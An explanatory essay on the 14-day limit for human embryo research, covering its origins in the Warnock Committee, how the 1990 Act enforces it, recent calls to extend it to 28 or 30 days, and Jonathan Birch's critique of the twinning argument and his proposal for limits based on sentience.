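# The 14-day rule for embryo research as a model for precautionary line-drawing

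## What is the 14-day rule, and why 14 days?

The 14-day rule limits how long scientists may keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for research. They must stop 14 days after fertilisation, or when a structure called the primitive streak appears, if that happens sooner. A British committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and the UK Parliament made it law in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. More than a dozen countries, including India and China, now have the same limit. The rule has drawn interest well beyond embryology because a society managed to set a fixed limit even though it could not agree on the embryo's moral status.

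### The setting

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means joining egg and sperm outside the body and transferring the resulting embryo to a woman's uterus. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in Oldham in 1978. Clinics that fertilised several eggs to achieve one pregnancy could have embryos left over. Scientists wanted to study these embryos, and sometimes to create others for research, to improve IVF and understand inherited disease. No British statute covered IVF or embryo research. The Warnock Committee later wrote of a public anxiety that "events were moving too fast for their implications to be assimilated" (quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*).

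The government set up the committee in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). Its sixteen members had instructions not to consider abortion. Much of what outsiders know about their discussions comes from the sociologist Sarah Franklin, who found most of the committee's files in a government repository in 2016. At their main debate on embryo research, on 9 November 1983, the members had a tally of the letters received so far. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos (Franklin, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*).

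Letter-writers are a poor sample of the public, and organisations were more evenly divided. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) reviewed 97 submissions in which organisations addressed embryo research, and counted 33 in favour, 36 against, and 28 that were inconclusive or impossible to classify.

### The first three weeks of development

The argument over where to stop turns on a handful of events, counted here in days from fertilisation.

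| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Egg and sperm join to form a single cell, which begins to divide |
| 5–6 | The embryo, by now a hollow ball of cells, starts to implant in the wall of the uterus |
| 11–14 | Implantation ends |
| About 15 | The primitive streak forms; after this the embryo can no longer split into identical twins |
| 22–23 | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close |

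The end of implantation is given as a range because the committee's papers differ. A briefing note gives day 11 or 12, while the minutes of a later meeting record implantation as complete by day 14.

Most cells of the early embryo form the placenta and membranes, while the fetus develops from a small disc of cells. The primitive streak is a thickening that appears on this disc and gives it a head end and a tail end. Usually one streak forms, but occasionally there are two, which can produce identical twins, and sometimes there are none.

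In 1979, before the British committee met, the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a 14-day limit in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*. The board held that the embryo deserves "profound respect" but does not have the full rights of a person, a position summarised in a later volume from the National Academies Press. It chose day 14 because implantation is normally complete by then. (Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* described the fourteen days as "the period before implantation", which is not quite right, since an embryo starts to implant in the first week.) The British committee chose the same limit but justified it differently.

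### The questions the committee set aside

Many witnesses, and some members, wanted to begin with the question of when life begins. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, explained why that question didn't help. Nobody denied that an embryo is alive and human, but so are eggs and sperm, and nothing follows from this about how anyone should treat them. She thought it was equally unhelpful to ask whether an embryo is a person. There are no agreed criteria for answering that, even though it looks like a question of fact, such as which species of wagtail a bird belongs to. On her account, to call something a person is already to have decided that law or morality should treat it as one.

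The committee declined to say when personhood begins and instead asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It concluded that the embryo has a "special status" and should have some protection in law, though less than a child or an adult. In its report, quoted in The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*, the committee said research should continue but be "subject to stringent controls and monitoring".

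That left the question of when research should stop, and one possible answer was the point at which an embryo might begin to feel. On a strict utilitarian view, which judges actions by the balance of pleasure over pain, an embryo that cannot feel pain has no suffering to weigh against the benefits of research. Robert Edwards, an IVF pioneer, reasoned this way. In paragraph 11.20 of its report, the committee said that such a view would set the limit a few days before the neural tube begins to close at 22 to 23 days, to exclude any possibility of pain. This would have been cautious, because a tube that has only begun to close is a long way from a working brain, but it would still have given researchers several more days than they got. The Home Office's chief inspector suggested a similar limit of 20 days, and the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, replied that the members would probably settle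 on something much earlier.

Warnock gave two reasons for not basing the limit on pain. The first is that research destroys the embryo, which is surely a harm whether or not it hurts. Anyone who denies this must hold that embryos do not count at all, in which case the absence of pain is irrelevant. The second is that if painlessness were enough, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought nobody would tolerate. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because it only defeats a rule against causing pain. The limit described in paragraph 11.20 would end research before the embryo could feel anything, so a scientist who went past it would break it even if they used anaesthetic.

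Sentience still played some part in the decision. In a later talk, reported in Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock report and the 14 day rule*, Warnock recalled that the members knew no nervous system develops before the primitive streak, so there was no risk of suffering before then. The 14-day limit was therefore stricter than people who cared only about pain were asking for.

### The streak and the individual

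In paragraph 11.22, the committee gave individuality as its reason for the limit. The objection to research was that each embryo is a potential human being, and the committee took the primitive streak, which appears at about day 15, to mark the start of the embryo's development as an individual. It wanted research to end before that. In a 2008 interview, Croft recalled that individuality was the argument that won over most of the committee, since nobody can tell before the streak forms whether an embryo will give rise to one individual, two or none.

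Anne McLaren, the developmental biologist on the committee, did much of the groundwork. Franklin shows that the briefing papers for the November meeting distinguished the early mass of cells from "the embryo proper", the small group of cells from which a fetus develops. Those papers probably drew on a discussion paper by McLaren that has never been found. The members set the limit in December 1983, and the minutes give several reasons. Some members said that scientists widely regarded 14 days as reasonable. Implantation would also be complete by then, and the primitive streak would be just beginning to form.

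The argument from twinning is easy to fault. If a cluster of cells might become two people, it is hard to see why it should matter less than one that will become a single person. *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (BMJ, 2021) calls the rule "a clever fudge" between incompatible views of the embryo, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch has since criticised the reasoning too. The people involved were candid about its weakness. Croft called the justification "tortuous" and doubted that it was intellectually defensible in the long run. According to a memo Croft wrote in October 1983, Warnock had no personal objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required a cut-off. Two years later she described the judgement behind the 14 days as intuitive and perhaps sentimental, adding that morality cannot do without sentiment.

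Under the recommendation in paragraph 11.30, researchers could use any embryo produced by IVF, whatever its origin, up to the end of the fourteenth day, subject to the conditions of a licence. Keeping one for longer would be a crime.

### The dissenters

Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research, more than on any other subject. Some opposed it altogether. Others objected to creating embryos to experiment on them, which the majority was willing to allow.

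The case against all embryo research was that an embryo can become a person, so the law should protect it as it protects actual persons, however few cells it has. Warnock replied that an embryo in a dish becomes a person only if someone transfers it to a uterus, and that an egg is a potential person in much the same sense, since it too will become one under certain conditions. Defenders of the argument answered that scientists had deliberately created these embryos only to destroy them. Warnock thought this was an objection to the scientists' motive rather than to the destruction, and the motive was to improve human life. She did not expect to persuade anyone, and wrote that the two sides had reached "a point of no reconciliation".

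Her reply does not answer the form of the objection made by the Catholic bishops, who had told the committee that the embryo is already "a human being with potential", as Hammond-Browning records. People who believe this are not relying on what the embryo might become, so they had no reason to prefer day 14 to day 1. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis made almost the only submission that clearly stated the view the majority ended up with, that an embryo's value grows as it develops.

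### Why a number

The committee could have named only a stage of development, without a number of days. Warnock's reason for wanting a number is now associated with one remark, that "everyone can count up to 14". She wrote it long after the report, in *Should the 14-day limit on human embryo research be extended?*, an essay that the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, published when she became a Companion of Honour at New Year 2017. She used nearly the same words in a later interview, excerpted in BioEdge's *Warnock reminisces about her famous report on embryo experimentation*, where she said that without a definite number of days the proposals would not have got through Parliament.

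In the essay, Warnock asks the reader to imagine a prosecution under a law that set the limit by developmental stage. The scientist could argue that this embryo was developing unusually slowly and had not reached the forbidden stage. Experts would then have to investigate each case. With a limit in days, an inspector needs only the laboratory's records. Warnock had made a related point in a 2008 interview with Franklin and the embryologist Martin Johnson, saying that if the law named a stage, "some other scientist" would propose a different one and say it mattered more.

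Warnock accepted that the number was partly arbitrary and "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". The committee used biology to decide roughly where the limit should fall, then picked a particular day so that the law could be enforced. The limit restricted little research at the time, because laboratories mostly kept embryos for three to five days, and by Warnock's account nobody kept one beyond nine until 2016. But in a 1983 paper, the committee's officials warned that a breakthrough in technology could overturn the rationale for a cut-off based only on how long embryos could survive in a dish.

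### How the Act works

Parliament took six years to legislate, then chose to allow embryo research for limited purposes under strict conditions rather than ban it. Warnock had preferred to set the limit by a number of days rather than a developmental stage, but the law uses both.

Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body "except in pursuance of a licence". It then lists what no licence can authorise, starting with "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The legal test is therefore a stage of development. Under the next subsection, the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" no later than "the end of the period of 14 days", which prevents arguments about when that stage arrives. The period starts on the day the gametes (the egg and sperm) are mixed, and time in storage does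 not count.

The day of mixing counts as the first day. If a laboratory mixes egg and sperm on 1 March, it must stop by the end of 14 March, even if no streak is visible. If a streak appears on 12 March, it must stop then. An embryo frozen after five days and thawed a year later has nine days left. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that Parliament has since changed the starting point to the day on which "the process of creating the embryo began". This wording can also cover embryos made without mixing egg and sperm.

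The Act also created the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which issues separate licences for treatment, storage and research. Its chair cannot be a doctor or someone who works with embryos. Each licence restricts the work to named premises and a named supervisor. The holder must keep records in the form the HFEA specifies and admit its inspectors at any reasonable time. The HFEA normally inspects once a year. A laboratory may not use an embryo assigned to research for anything else, including treatment.

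Keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears or past the fourteenth day carries up to ten years in prison, a fine or both, compared with up to two years in prison for keeping one without a licence. A licence-holder has a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence to avoid the offence. In England and Wales, a prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

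The HFEA cannot make exceptions, however valuable the experiment, because the limit binds the regulator as well as scientists. When the HFEA came to favour a longer limit, it could only recommend that the government change the law.

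## Why did the limit last, and why is it now contested?

The 14-day limit has stood in British law since 1990, and Parliament left it unchanged when it amended the Act in 2008. One explanation is that the rule was well designed, since anyone can count the days and a trusted regulator inspects the laboratories. The other is that the rule banned something scientists could not do anyway. Jonathan Birch favours the second explanation. So does Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, who wrote in December 2026 that the ban had "little if any effect in restricting scientists' freedom" (quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*).

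### Testing the explanations against the dates

The dates mostly support Birch and Smajdor. Conventional methods kept human embryos alive for six or seven days, according to *Mechanisms of human embryo development*, so for 26 years the legal limit was about a week longer than most laboratories could keep embryos alive. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, wrote that there was "no scientific prospect" of going past the limit during that time. Parliament's decision to keep the limit in 2008 therefore did not prevent any experiments.

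In 2016 two laboratories nearly reached the limit, and calls to extend it followed within months. By 2024 the regulator itself was asking for an extension. The rule was as clear in 2016 as it had ever been, and the same regulator enforced it, so the timing suggests that clarity and trust were not enough to protect the limit.

The obstacle to growing human embryos for longer was mainly technical. No 14-day limit applies to mice, yet mouse embryologists had tried since the 1970s to grow embryos through the stage of implantation, with little success until 2012, as Morris (2017) recounts in *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*. The law may also have held the technique back, since few people would work on growing embryos to a stage at which they must destroy them. The Progress Educational Trust makes a similar argument in *PET in the news recommendation to extend the 14 day rule*, saying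 that the limit puts researchers off projects that even approach 14 days because permission and funding are harder to get.

The rule's clarity did help to secure compliance. Both of the 2016 teams stopped before day 14. One of them worked in New York, where no federal statute required it to stop, but it kept to what Morris calls "an internationally agreed limit". A well-known limit could therefore restrain scientists even without a criminal penalty, at least for a while, although they still asked for a different one.

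### The 2016 experiments

The method came from mouse research in Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory in Cambridge, where Morris had worked. In 2012 the group placed mouse embryos on a soft, protein-coated gel and fed them a medium containing serum from human umbilical cords. About 80% attached to the gel, and around half of those developed into the cup-like structure that a mouse embryo normally forms in the uterus. The group refined the method over the next few years and applied it to human embryos. It also taught the procedure to Alessia Deglincerti, of Ali Brivanlou's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York, so a second team could check the results.

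Both teams published in 2016, Deglincerti and colleagues in *Nature* and Shahbazi and colleagues in *Nature Cell Biology*. They used donated embryos, which attached to the culture dish much as they would to the wall of the uterus, though the dish contained no uterine tissue (*Self-Organization of Stem Cell Colonies and of Early Mammalian Embryos*). The embryos lived for up to 13 days and formed the flat disc from which a fetus develops, the cavity that becomes the amniotic sac, the beginnings of a yolk sac and two kinds of placental cell. This surprised biologists, many of whom had assumed that an embryo needed its mother's tissues to take shape at this stage.

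Because of the 14-day limit, the teams ended the experiments before gastrulation, the process in which the disc forms the three layers of cells that build the body. Their results therefore do not show how long the embryos could have survived. Other researchers later added a three-dimensional gel and reached the gastrula stage, and macaque embryos have lived in the laboratory to at least day 20. These results do not establish that a human embryo could survive to day 28. Still, in a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, whereas previously the technology would have failed before then.

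### Who has proposed what

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a scientific association that publishes guidelines for the field, was the first to relax its position. Its 2016 guidelines had forbidden growing embryos beyond 14 days, but in May 2021 it lifted that ban. Under the new guidelines, such a project may go ahead after specialist review, but only where national law allows it and the public broadly supports it. Guidelines cannot override a statute, so some headlines overstated the change when they announced the end of the 14-day rule. The introduction to Jones and Wee's *Tinkering with embryos up to a limit of 14 days is wrong*, a critique from the Anscombe Centre for Bioethics, accepted that the guidelines had no legal force but predicted that pressure would mount in Britain, the United States and Australia. The guidelines contain no replacement limit, so a country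 that dropped the 14-day rule would have to set its own.

Later proposals named a new limit of 28 days. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the Dutch limit from 14 days to 28, as the law firm Bristows reported in *Human embryo research*. In 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said the research would serve only purposes already in the Act and that the embryo's special status would remain "a guiding principle" (HFEA). An international group of experts then published a "roadmap" to 28 days (BioNews).

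In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a 30-day limit, with close review and oversight. In June it had said that its project was meant to inform the government about the options, not to advocate any one of them.

These are all recommendations, and the law in Britain has not changed. In July 2025 the government said it had "no current plans" to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025)). In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Baroness Blake of Leeds, speaking for the government, said it had no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session but was considering options (Hansard (2026)). Both statements came before the Nuffield report. Even the HFEA seems to have other priorities. In its briefing for the debate, it asked for stronger patient protection, power over online clinics and the ability to impose fines, but did not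 mention the 14-day limit (HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026)).

### Why 28 or 30?

One reason for choosing 28 days is that the neural tube has closed by about then. Closure is a visible sign that comes before neurons and sensations arise, according to extracts in Briefly's *Human embryo research*. The Warnock Committee described a pain-based limit that fell a few days before the tube *begins* to close. A 28-day limit is based on the end of closure, which allows about a week more. It would probably still be safe, since the first neurons with working connections appear late in the fifth week. A 30-day limit would reduce the margin to a few days.

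Supporters of a 30-day limit who commented on the Nuffield report gave scientific reasons. Norah Fogarty, who lectures at King's College London, said the longer limit would let researchers observe the stages at which congenital conditions and miscarriage arise. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute said that organs such as the heart begin to form between days 14 and 30 (Science Media Centre).

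Neither reason supports a longer limit for people who accepted the original one because they believe an individual begins with the primitive streak. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her own children after IVF, told the Lords that longer research might lead to treatments, but that "individuation and identity are significant to moral status" and the limit should stay (Hansard). The ethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord see no "compelling moral arguments" against doubling the limit in countries that already allow embryo research (Lancaster University's *Double time limit for embryo research*). People's views on an extension depend a good deal on the twinning argument, since those who never found it convincing concede little by allowing research on day 15.

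### The medical case

By Morris's figures, almost half of all fertilised eggs are lost before the woman knows she is pregnant, and as many as 20% of the remaining pregnancies fail in the first seven weeks. In total, some 60–70% of human embryos die, most of them because of faults in development. Biologists know little about how these faults arise, because their knowledge of the embryo after implantation comes mainly from a historical collection of preserved specimens.

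The figures support a longer limit less strongly than they appear to. A woman usually misses her period about two weeks after fertilisation, so researchers are already allowed to study the stage at which much of the largest group dies. A longer limit would mainly help them study the later losses and disorders that begin as the organs form. The IVF specialist Simon Fishel expects "enormous" benefits for medical research from a limit of around 28 days, and argues that researchers can learn only a limited amount about human development from animal experiments (BioEdge).

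Smajdor calls the benefits to patients of a longer limit "profoundly speculative". Scientists once said that embryonic stem cells would bring cures for all kinds of diseases, and she thinks those claims now look exaggerated. The people who promise benefits from a longer limit also stand to gain most directly from it.

She is right that nobody can say which treatments would follow, or when. The case for gaining knowledge is stronger. The 2016 experiments changed what biologists believed about implantation as soon as they were published, and observing the next two weeks of development would very likely change what biologists believe about how organs form. Whether that knowledge justifies destroying older embryos is a moral question, and a person might well answer it differently if the expected benefit were knowledge rather than cures.

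### What the public dialogues found

Surveys have suggested for some years that the British public is open to a longer limit. The Progress Educational Trust, which supports an extension, cites a YouGov poll for the BBC in 2017 and an Ipsos survey that it commissioned in 2022. But people answering a poll may never have considered the question before, so two organisations set up longer discussions.

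The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British research programme, held the earlier public dialogue in 2023 with 70 participants. They largely agreed that research into later development could benefit fertility and health, though some worried that it might lead to genetically altered humans (Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension*).

The Nuffield Council's public dialogue was larger. In 2026 the council brought about 110 people, broadly representative of the UK population, to a citizens' summit, and held separate conversations with groups that medical research often overlooks. It gave participants three possible approaches to the rule and nine fictional scenes to help them consider each approach (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*). In one scene, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith, and in another,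 a woman and her aunt, a doctor, discuss research into repeated miscarriage. Fogarty reads the results as support for research into miscarriage, stillbirth and congenital conditions, and argues that scientists cannot do this research properly without a longer limit.

A group of 110 is a normal size for this kind of exercise. It is too small to measure national opinion precisely, but it can show what people think after hearing the arguments. The information they receive is therefore especially important, and Smajdor's complaint is stronger on this point. She notes that the prospect of future benefits swayed the participants, who had learned of those benefits from scientists. If the forecasts are too hopeful, the public's support is probably too strong as well. Supporting research into miscarriage is also not quite the same as choosing day 30 as the limit.

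### Is an extension a slippery slope?

Soon after the 2016 experiments, Warnock warned that if the limit moved, opponents of embryo research would say their fears had come true. She was only predicting how others would react, although BioEdge, which agrees with those opponents, counted her among the people crying "slippery slope". People who had accepted embryo research because the limit was fixed might feel that scientists had broken a bargain.

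Opponents of an extension, including Blackshaw and Rodger in 2021, worry that the limit will be moved in a series of small political steps. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* argues that 28 days looks like a small change once a society has accepted 14. Parliament would probably have refused 28 days in 1990, but people judge each new request against the limit they are used to, and researchers have a reason to ask again whenever their technique can keep embryos alive up to the current limit. The limit could therefore move from 14 days to, say, 60 in stages, without anyone having to defend the whole change.

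Events so far fit part of this prediction. Scientists did ask for more time once they could use it, and the new limit under discussion has risen from 28 days to 30. But the legal limit is still 14 days ten years after the experiments, so any slide has been slow.

Supporters of an extension can also reply that Parliament is doing its job, not sliding down a slippery slope, when it changes a law openly, for stated reasons and after a vote. That is a fair answer about procedure, but Parliament's reasons also matter. If it moves the limit to 30 days because researchers could learn a lot from days 15 to 30, the same reason will support another extension, because they could also learn a lot from the next fortnight. A limit tied to the developing nervous system would give a later Parliament some grounds for refusing, although the primitive streak was supposed to do that too.

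In the June debate, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument (Hansard). Ministers make statutory instruments under powers given by an Act, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject them, often after a short debate. A government with that power could move the limit again without passing a new Act, which would make each further extension easier.

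## What does Jonathan Birch say the rule shows?

Jonathan Birch is a philosopher who led the evidence review that brought octopuses, crabs and lobsters under the UK's animal welfare law in 2022. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he asks how a society should treat beings when nobody can be sure whether they feel anything, such as unresponsive patients with brain injuries, fetuses, insects and AI systems. He discusses the 14-day rule mainly as a warning. In his view it was a strategic compromise, which people accepted for tactical reasons while their values remained in conflict.

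Birch would rather aim for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different values each accept a policy for good reasons of their own. One of Birch's examples is pain relief for newborn babies. In the 1980s many doctors doubted that newborns feel pain, and surgeons often operated on them with little or no anaesthetic. Researchers then found that surgery set off dangerous stress responses in the babies, which gave even doctors who still doubted the pain a reason to use anaesthetics.

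### How Birch would have a society decide

Birch starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral or religious outlook supports. To apply it to doubtful cases, he introduces the term "sentience candidate". A system is a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that "it would be irresponsible to ignore", and the evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He calls a system an investigation priority if the evidence falls short but further research might change that, and human activity may be putting the system at risk.

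Neuroscientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce sentience, and Birch takes a range of their theories seriously. On the most restrictive theory, sentience requires areas of the prefrontal cortex that only primates have. On the most generous, the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region at the top of the brainstem, is enough, as is any structure that does the same job in another animal. Birch leaves out theories beyond this range, such as the idea that a spinal cord can feel by itself, because they have too little evidence to guide policy.

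Once something is a sentience candidate, people who might harm it must consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. Birch wants experts to judge whether something is a candidate, and ordinary citizens to judge proportionality. Judging proportionality involves weighing, say, medical progress against a risk of suffering, and he thinks nobody is an expert on how much each should count. When advisers settle such questions by their own values, he calls it the "tyranny of expert values". His example is Britain's school closures in March 2020, when scientists advised the government to close schools to protect hospitals. Their advice included an unstated judgement that protecting hospitals was worth the harm to children.

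Birch proposes a panel of about 150 people, selected at random to reflect the population. They would question experts for several days and assess each policy option against four tests.

| Test | What the panel decides |
|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Whether the option could ever be acceptable, given the society's shared values. Lawyers first remove any that violate absolute human rights |
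| Adequacy | Whether it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduces it as much as any permissible option would |
| Reasonable necessity | Whether it avoids harms and costs beyond those needed to make it adequate |
| Consistency | Whether it fits with how the society handles comparable risks, and whether it would create a serious new one |

Experts would estimate how much each option reduces the risk, but the panel would decide how much risk is acceptable. Elected representatives could then adopt, amend or overturn the panel's recommendations.

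### The argument from twinning

The Warnock Committee gave individuality as its reason for the limit. Birch sets out the most charitable version of the reasoning that he can find:

1. An embryo has moral status if, and only if, it could be the first stage in the life of an individual human.
2. When an embryo splits into identical twins, neither twin existed before the split.
3. Every individual begins at the same stage of development, whether or not the embryo splits.
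4. So an embryo has moral status if, and only if, it has passed the last stage at which twinning can happen.

Birch doubts all three premises. The first ties moral status to individuality, which few people on either side of the debate would accept. Those who care about sentience will say that an embryo at day 15 may be an individual but cannot feel anything, while those who believe all human life is sacred will say that a day-old embryo is alive and human, whether or not it later splits. The premise also fits badly with the committee's view that embryos deserve some legal protection from the start.

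Birch offers an alternative to the claim about twins, though that claim seems more natural. Perhaps both twins begin at conception and at first share the same cells, much as two bus routes can share a street before they part. Oddly, whether a five-day-old embryo is one individual or two would then depend on what happens to it several days later. But this is not a contradiction, so someone could consistently hold that both twins were there from day 1.

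Most embryos never split. Even if twins begin when an embryo splits, the argument applies to other embryos only if every individual begins at the same stage. Someone could reply that an ordinary embryo is an individual from fertilisation and that twins are an exception.

The biology also does not fully fit the argument. Birch notes that conjoined twins can still form after the primitive streak appears. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, points out that two embryos can merge into one before the streak appears, so merging as well as splitting complicates the question of when an individual begins.

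Birch does not mention a further gap. His three premises show at most that no individual exists while twinning is still possible, which leaves open whether one exists as soon as twinning becomes impossible. The bioethicist Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, thinks the committee only needed the weaker claim. On her reading, the committee offered some assurance that there was no single identifiable being to worry about before day 14, and took no position on what the embryo became afterwards.

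Chan's reading fits better with the committee's refusal to say when life begins. In its report, the committee called answers to that question "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" (quoted in *The beginning of becoming a human*). But the weaker argument relies on the same assumptions about twins, so Birch's counterexample works against it too.

### Did the committee believe its own argument?

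Birch "cannot imagine for a moment" that this reasoning persuaded the committee. He suspects that most members found 14 days strategically acceptable and then wanted a justification that sounded principled. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, called the justification "tortuous", and Warnock admitted that the number could have been slightly different. Both remarks support Birch's suspicion.

But Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, seems to have meant it. Cavaliere quotes her as saying that if she had to pick a stage "when I began being me", it would be this one. Croft's recollection that individuality won over most of the members also suggests that the argument was sincere. Probably some members found it convincing and others accepted it because it gave them a limit they could defend.

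How far the rule was a compromise is also debatable. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, argue that supporters of research gave up very little under the limit, while opponents gave up their preference for a complete ban. Many opponents never agreed to this. By Cavaliere's count, three committee members opposed all embryo research and refused to endorse the recommendation, and campaigners kept lobbying against it. The compromise was largely between people who already accepted some research but disagreed about how much to allow.

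### Was the public involved?

Birch writes that "the public was not substantially involved in the discussion", and that a group of mostly experts made the value judgements. Matthews and colleagues, who include the sociologist Sarah Franklin, however, describe "extensive public and stakeholder engagement" behind both the American report of 1979 and the British one of 1984, and suggest that this may be why the rule lasted.

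Matthews and colleagues report that the American board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public. Cavaliere reports that the British committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Warnock recalled in Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule* that the members spent "a whole year really listening to people". Cavaliere adds that the committee never published this evidence or explained how it affected the recommendations.

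More people responded once the report was out. One petition to the House of Commons, with 2,962 signatures, asked for a ban on research that was not solely for the benefit of the embryo concerned (Hansard, *Human Embryos*, 1984). A minister reported that by April 1985 the government had heard from 171 organisations about the research proposals, 99 broadly in favour and 72 against (Hansard, 1985). It had also received more than 4,000 letters from individuals, nearly all of them worried about embryo research. In December another minister told MPs they could read an organisation's evidence in the Library if the organisation had agreed (Hansard, 1985).

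Matthews and colleagues are right that a great many people had their say. But nobody brought together a representative group of citizens, gave them the facts and asked them to weigh the options, which is what Birch means by involving the public. The government described the committee's members as coming from "a wide range of professions and interests" (Hansard), but that does not make them a cross-section of the population. The letters did not decide the outcome either, since Britain would probably have banned the research if they had.

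Birch's charge that experts imposed their values applies better to the committee's report than to the Act. Parliament voted the limit into law after six years of public argument, and Birch himself wants elected representatives to have the final say.

### The case for compromise

Cavaliere thinks the 14-day limit is valuable because it was a compromise. In her view, critics who call the line arbitrary or inconsistent misunderstand the committee's job, which was to produce workable rules for people with incompatible beliefs. The committee could do that without a perfect theory of the embryo. On this view, Birch can refute the argument from twinning without weakening the main reason for the rule.

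She also argues that research improves people's lives but cannot continue without public trust, so there is good reason to preserve that trust by accommodating opposing views as far as possible. She accepts that this argument can lead to paternalism, or to treating people's convictions merely as something to manage so that research can go on. She therefore adds a second argument, based on respect for the different values people hold.

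Chan calls the rule a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that groups can use together even though they understand it differently. A scientist might see the limit as permission to do research, while a worried citizen sees it as protection for the embryo. Chan thinks the exact position of the limit mattered less than having one backed by political legitimacy and criminal penalties.

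In the 1980s, the philosopher John Harris objected to this way of making policy. As Cavaliere reports, he thought that the committee gave too much weight to people's feelings, and that feelings deserve respect only if they help to save lives or make the world better. He is right that a strong feeling is not always a good reason. But people who oppose embryo research do not accept his test, so a government that adopted it would be taking his side in the dispute it was trying to settle.

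The defence of compromise also raises a problem for Birch, because an overlapping consensus on embryo research may never have been possible. Someone who believes that an embryo has the full rights of a person has no good reason to accept research on it at day 5, however well the discussion goes. Birch's panel would not change this, since he allows it to decide by majority vote and some members could be outvoted, as the dissenters on the Warnock Committee were.

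Birch can hope for agreement on the procedure. People who lose after a fair hearing by a representative panel have less reason to feel that experts overruled them. That would be an improvement on 1984, but it would not be a consensus on where the limit should be.

### Where would a limit based on sentience fall?

Birch then says that a limit meant only to prevent research on sentience candidates would fall at about 12 weeks.

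The figure comes from research on fetal pain. Many specialists have held that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks, because it lacks the necessary connections to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Stuart Derbyshire, a pain researcher, had been a leading critic of the idea of fetal pain, but he changed his mind. In 2020, he and John Bockmann argued that a simple kind of pain might be possible from as early as 12 weeks.

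Their first reason was new evidence suggesting that pain may not require the cortex. The second was that, even if it does, nerve fibres reach the subplate by about 12 weeks, and this layer, which develops before the cortex, may perform some of the same functions. The neuroscientists Bjorn Merker and Jaak Panksepp had already proposed theories in which the midbrain can produce feelings without a cortex, and Birch thinks those theories were reason enough for caution before 2020.

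Birch chooses 12 weeks because it is the earliest estimate he has found with credible evidence behind it, and he would move the line if the evidence changed. He does not claim that a fetus becomes sentient at that point. Some of the clearer signs of sentience come later. For example, a fetus starts to pull away from a needle at about 18 weeks, and a key midbrain structure has its mature layers only from about 16. In 2022 a working group of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that pain was unlikely before 28 weeks.

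This figure and the 14-day limit are counted from different starting points. Doctors usually count weeks of gestation from the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation, whereas the legal limit runs from the creation of the embryo. Twelve weeks of gestation is therefore about day 70 by the legal count, which is still five times the present limit and far longer than anyone can keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory.

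### Why day 22 is too cautious

Birch thinks the pain-based limit described in the Warnock report, a few days before day 22, is too cautious. Even just after the neural tube closes, the embryo has no brainstem and none of the midbrain structures that the most generous credible theories of sentience require.

He also appeals to consistency with organ donation. Surgeons may remove organs from a brain-dead donor whose spinal cord still works, because scientists broadly agree that a spinal cord cannot feel by itself. If that is acceptable, he argues, a newly closed neural tube is no reason to treat an embryo as possibly sentient.

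Birch is struck that the committee was so cautious about embryos when many surgeons still doubted that newborn babies feel pain. But the committee may have been reporting other people's caution, because in the passage he quotes, it attributes the idea of subtracting a few days to "proponents" of a limit based on pain.

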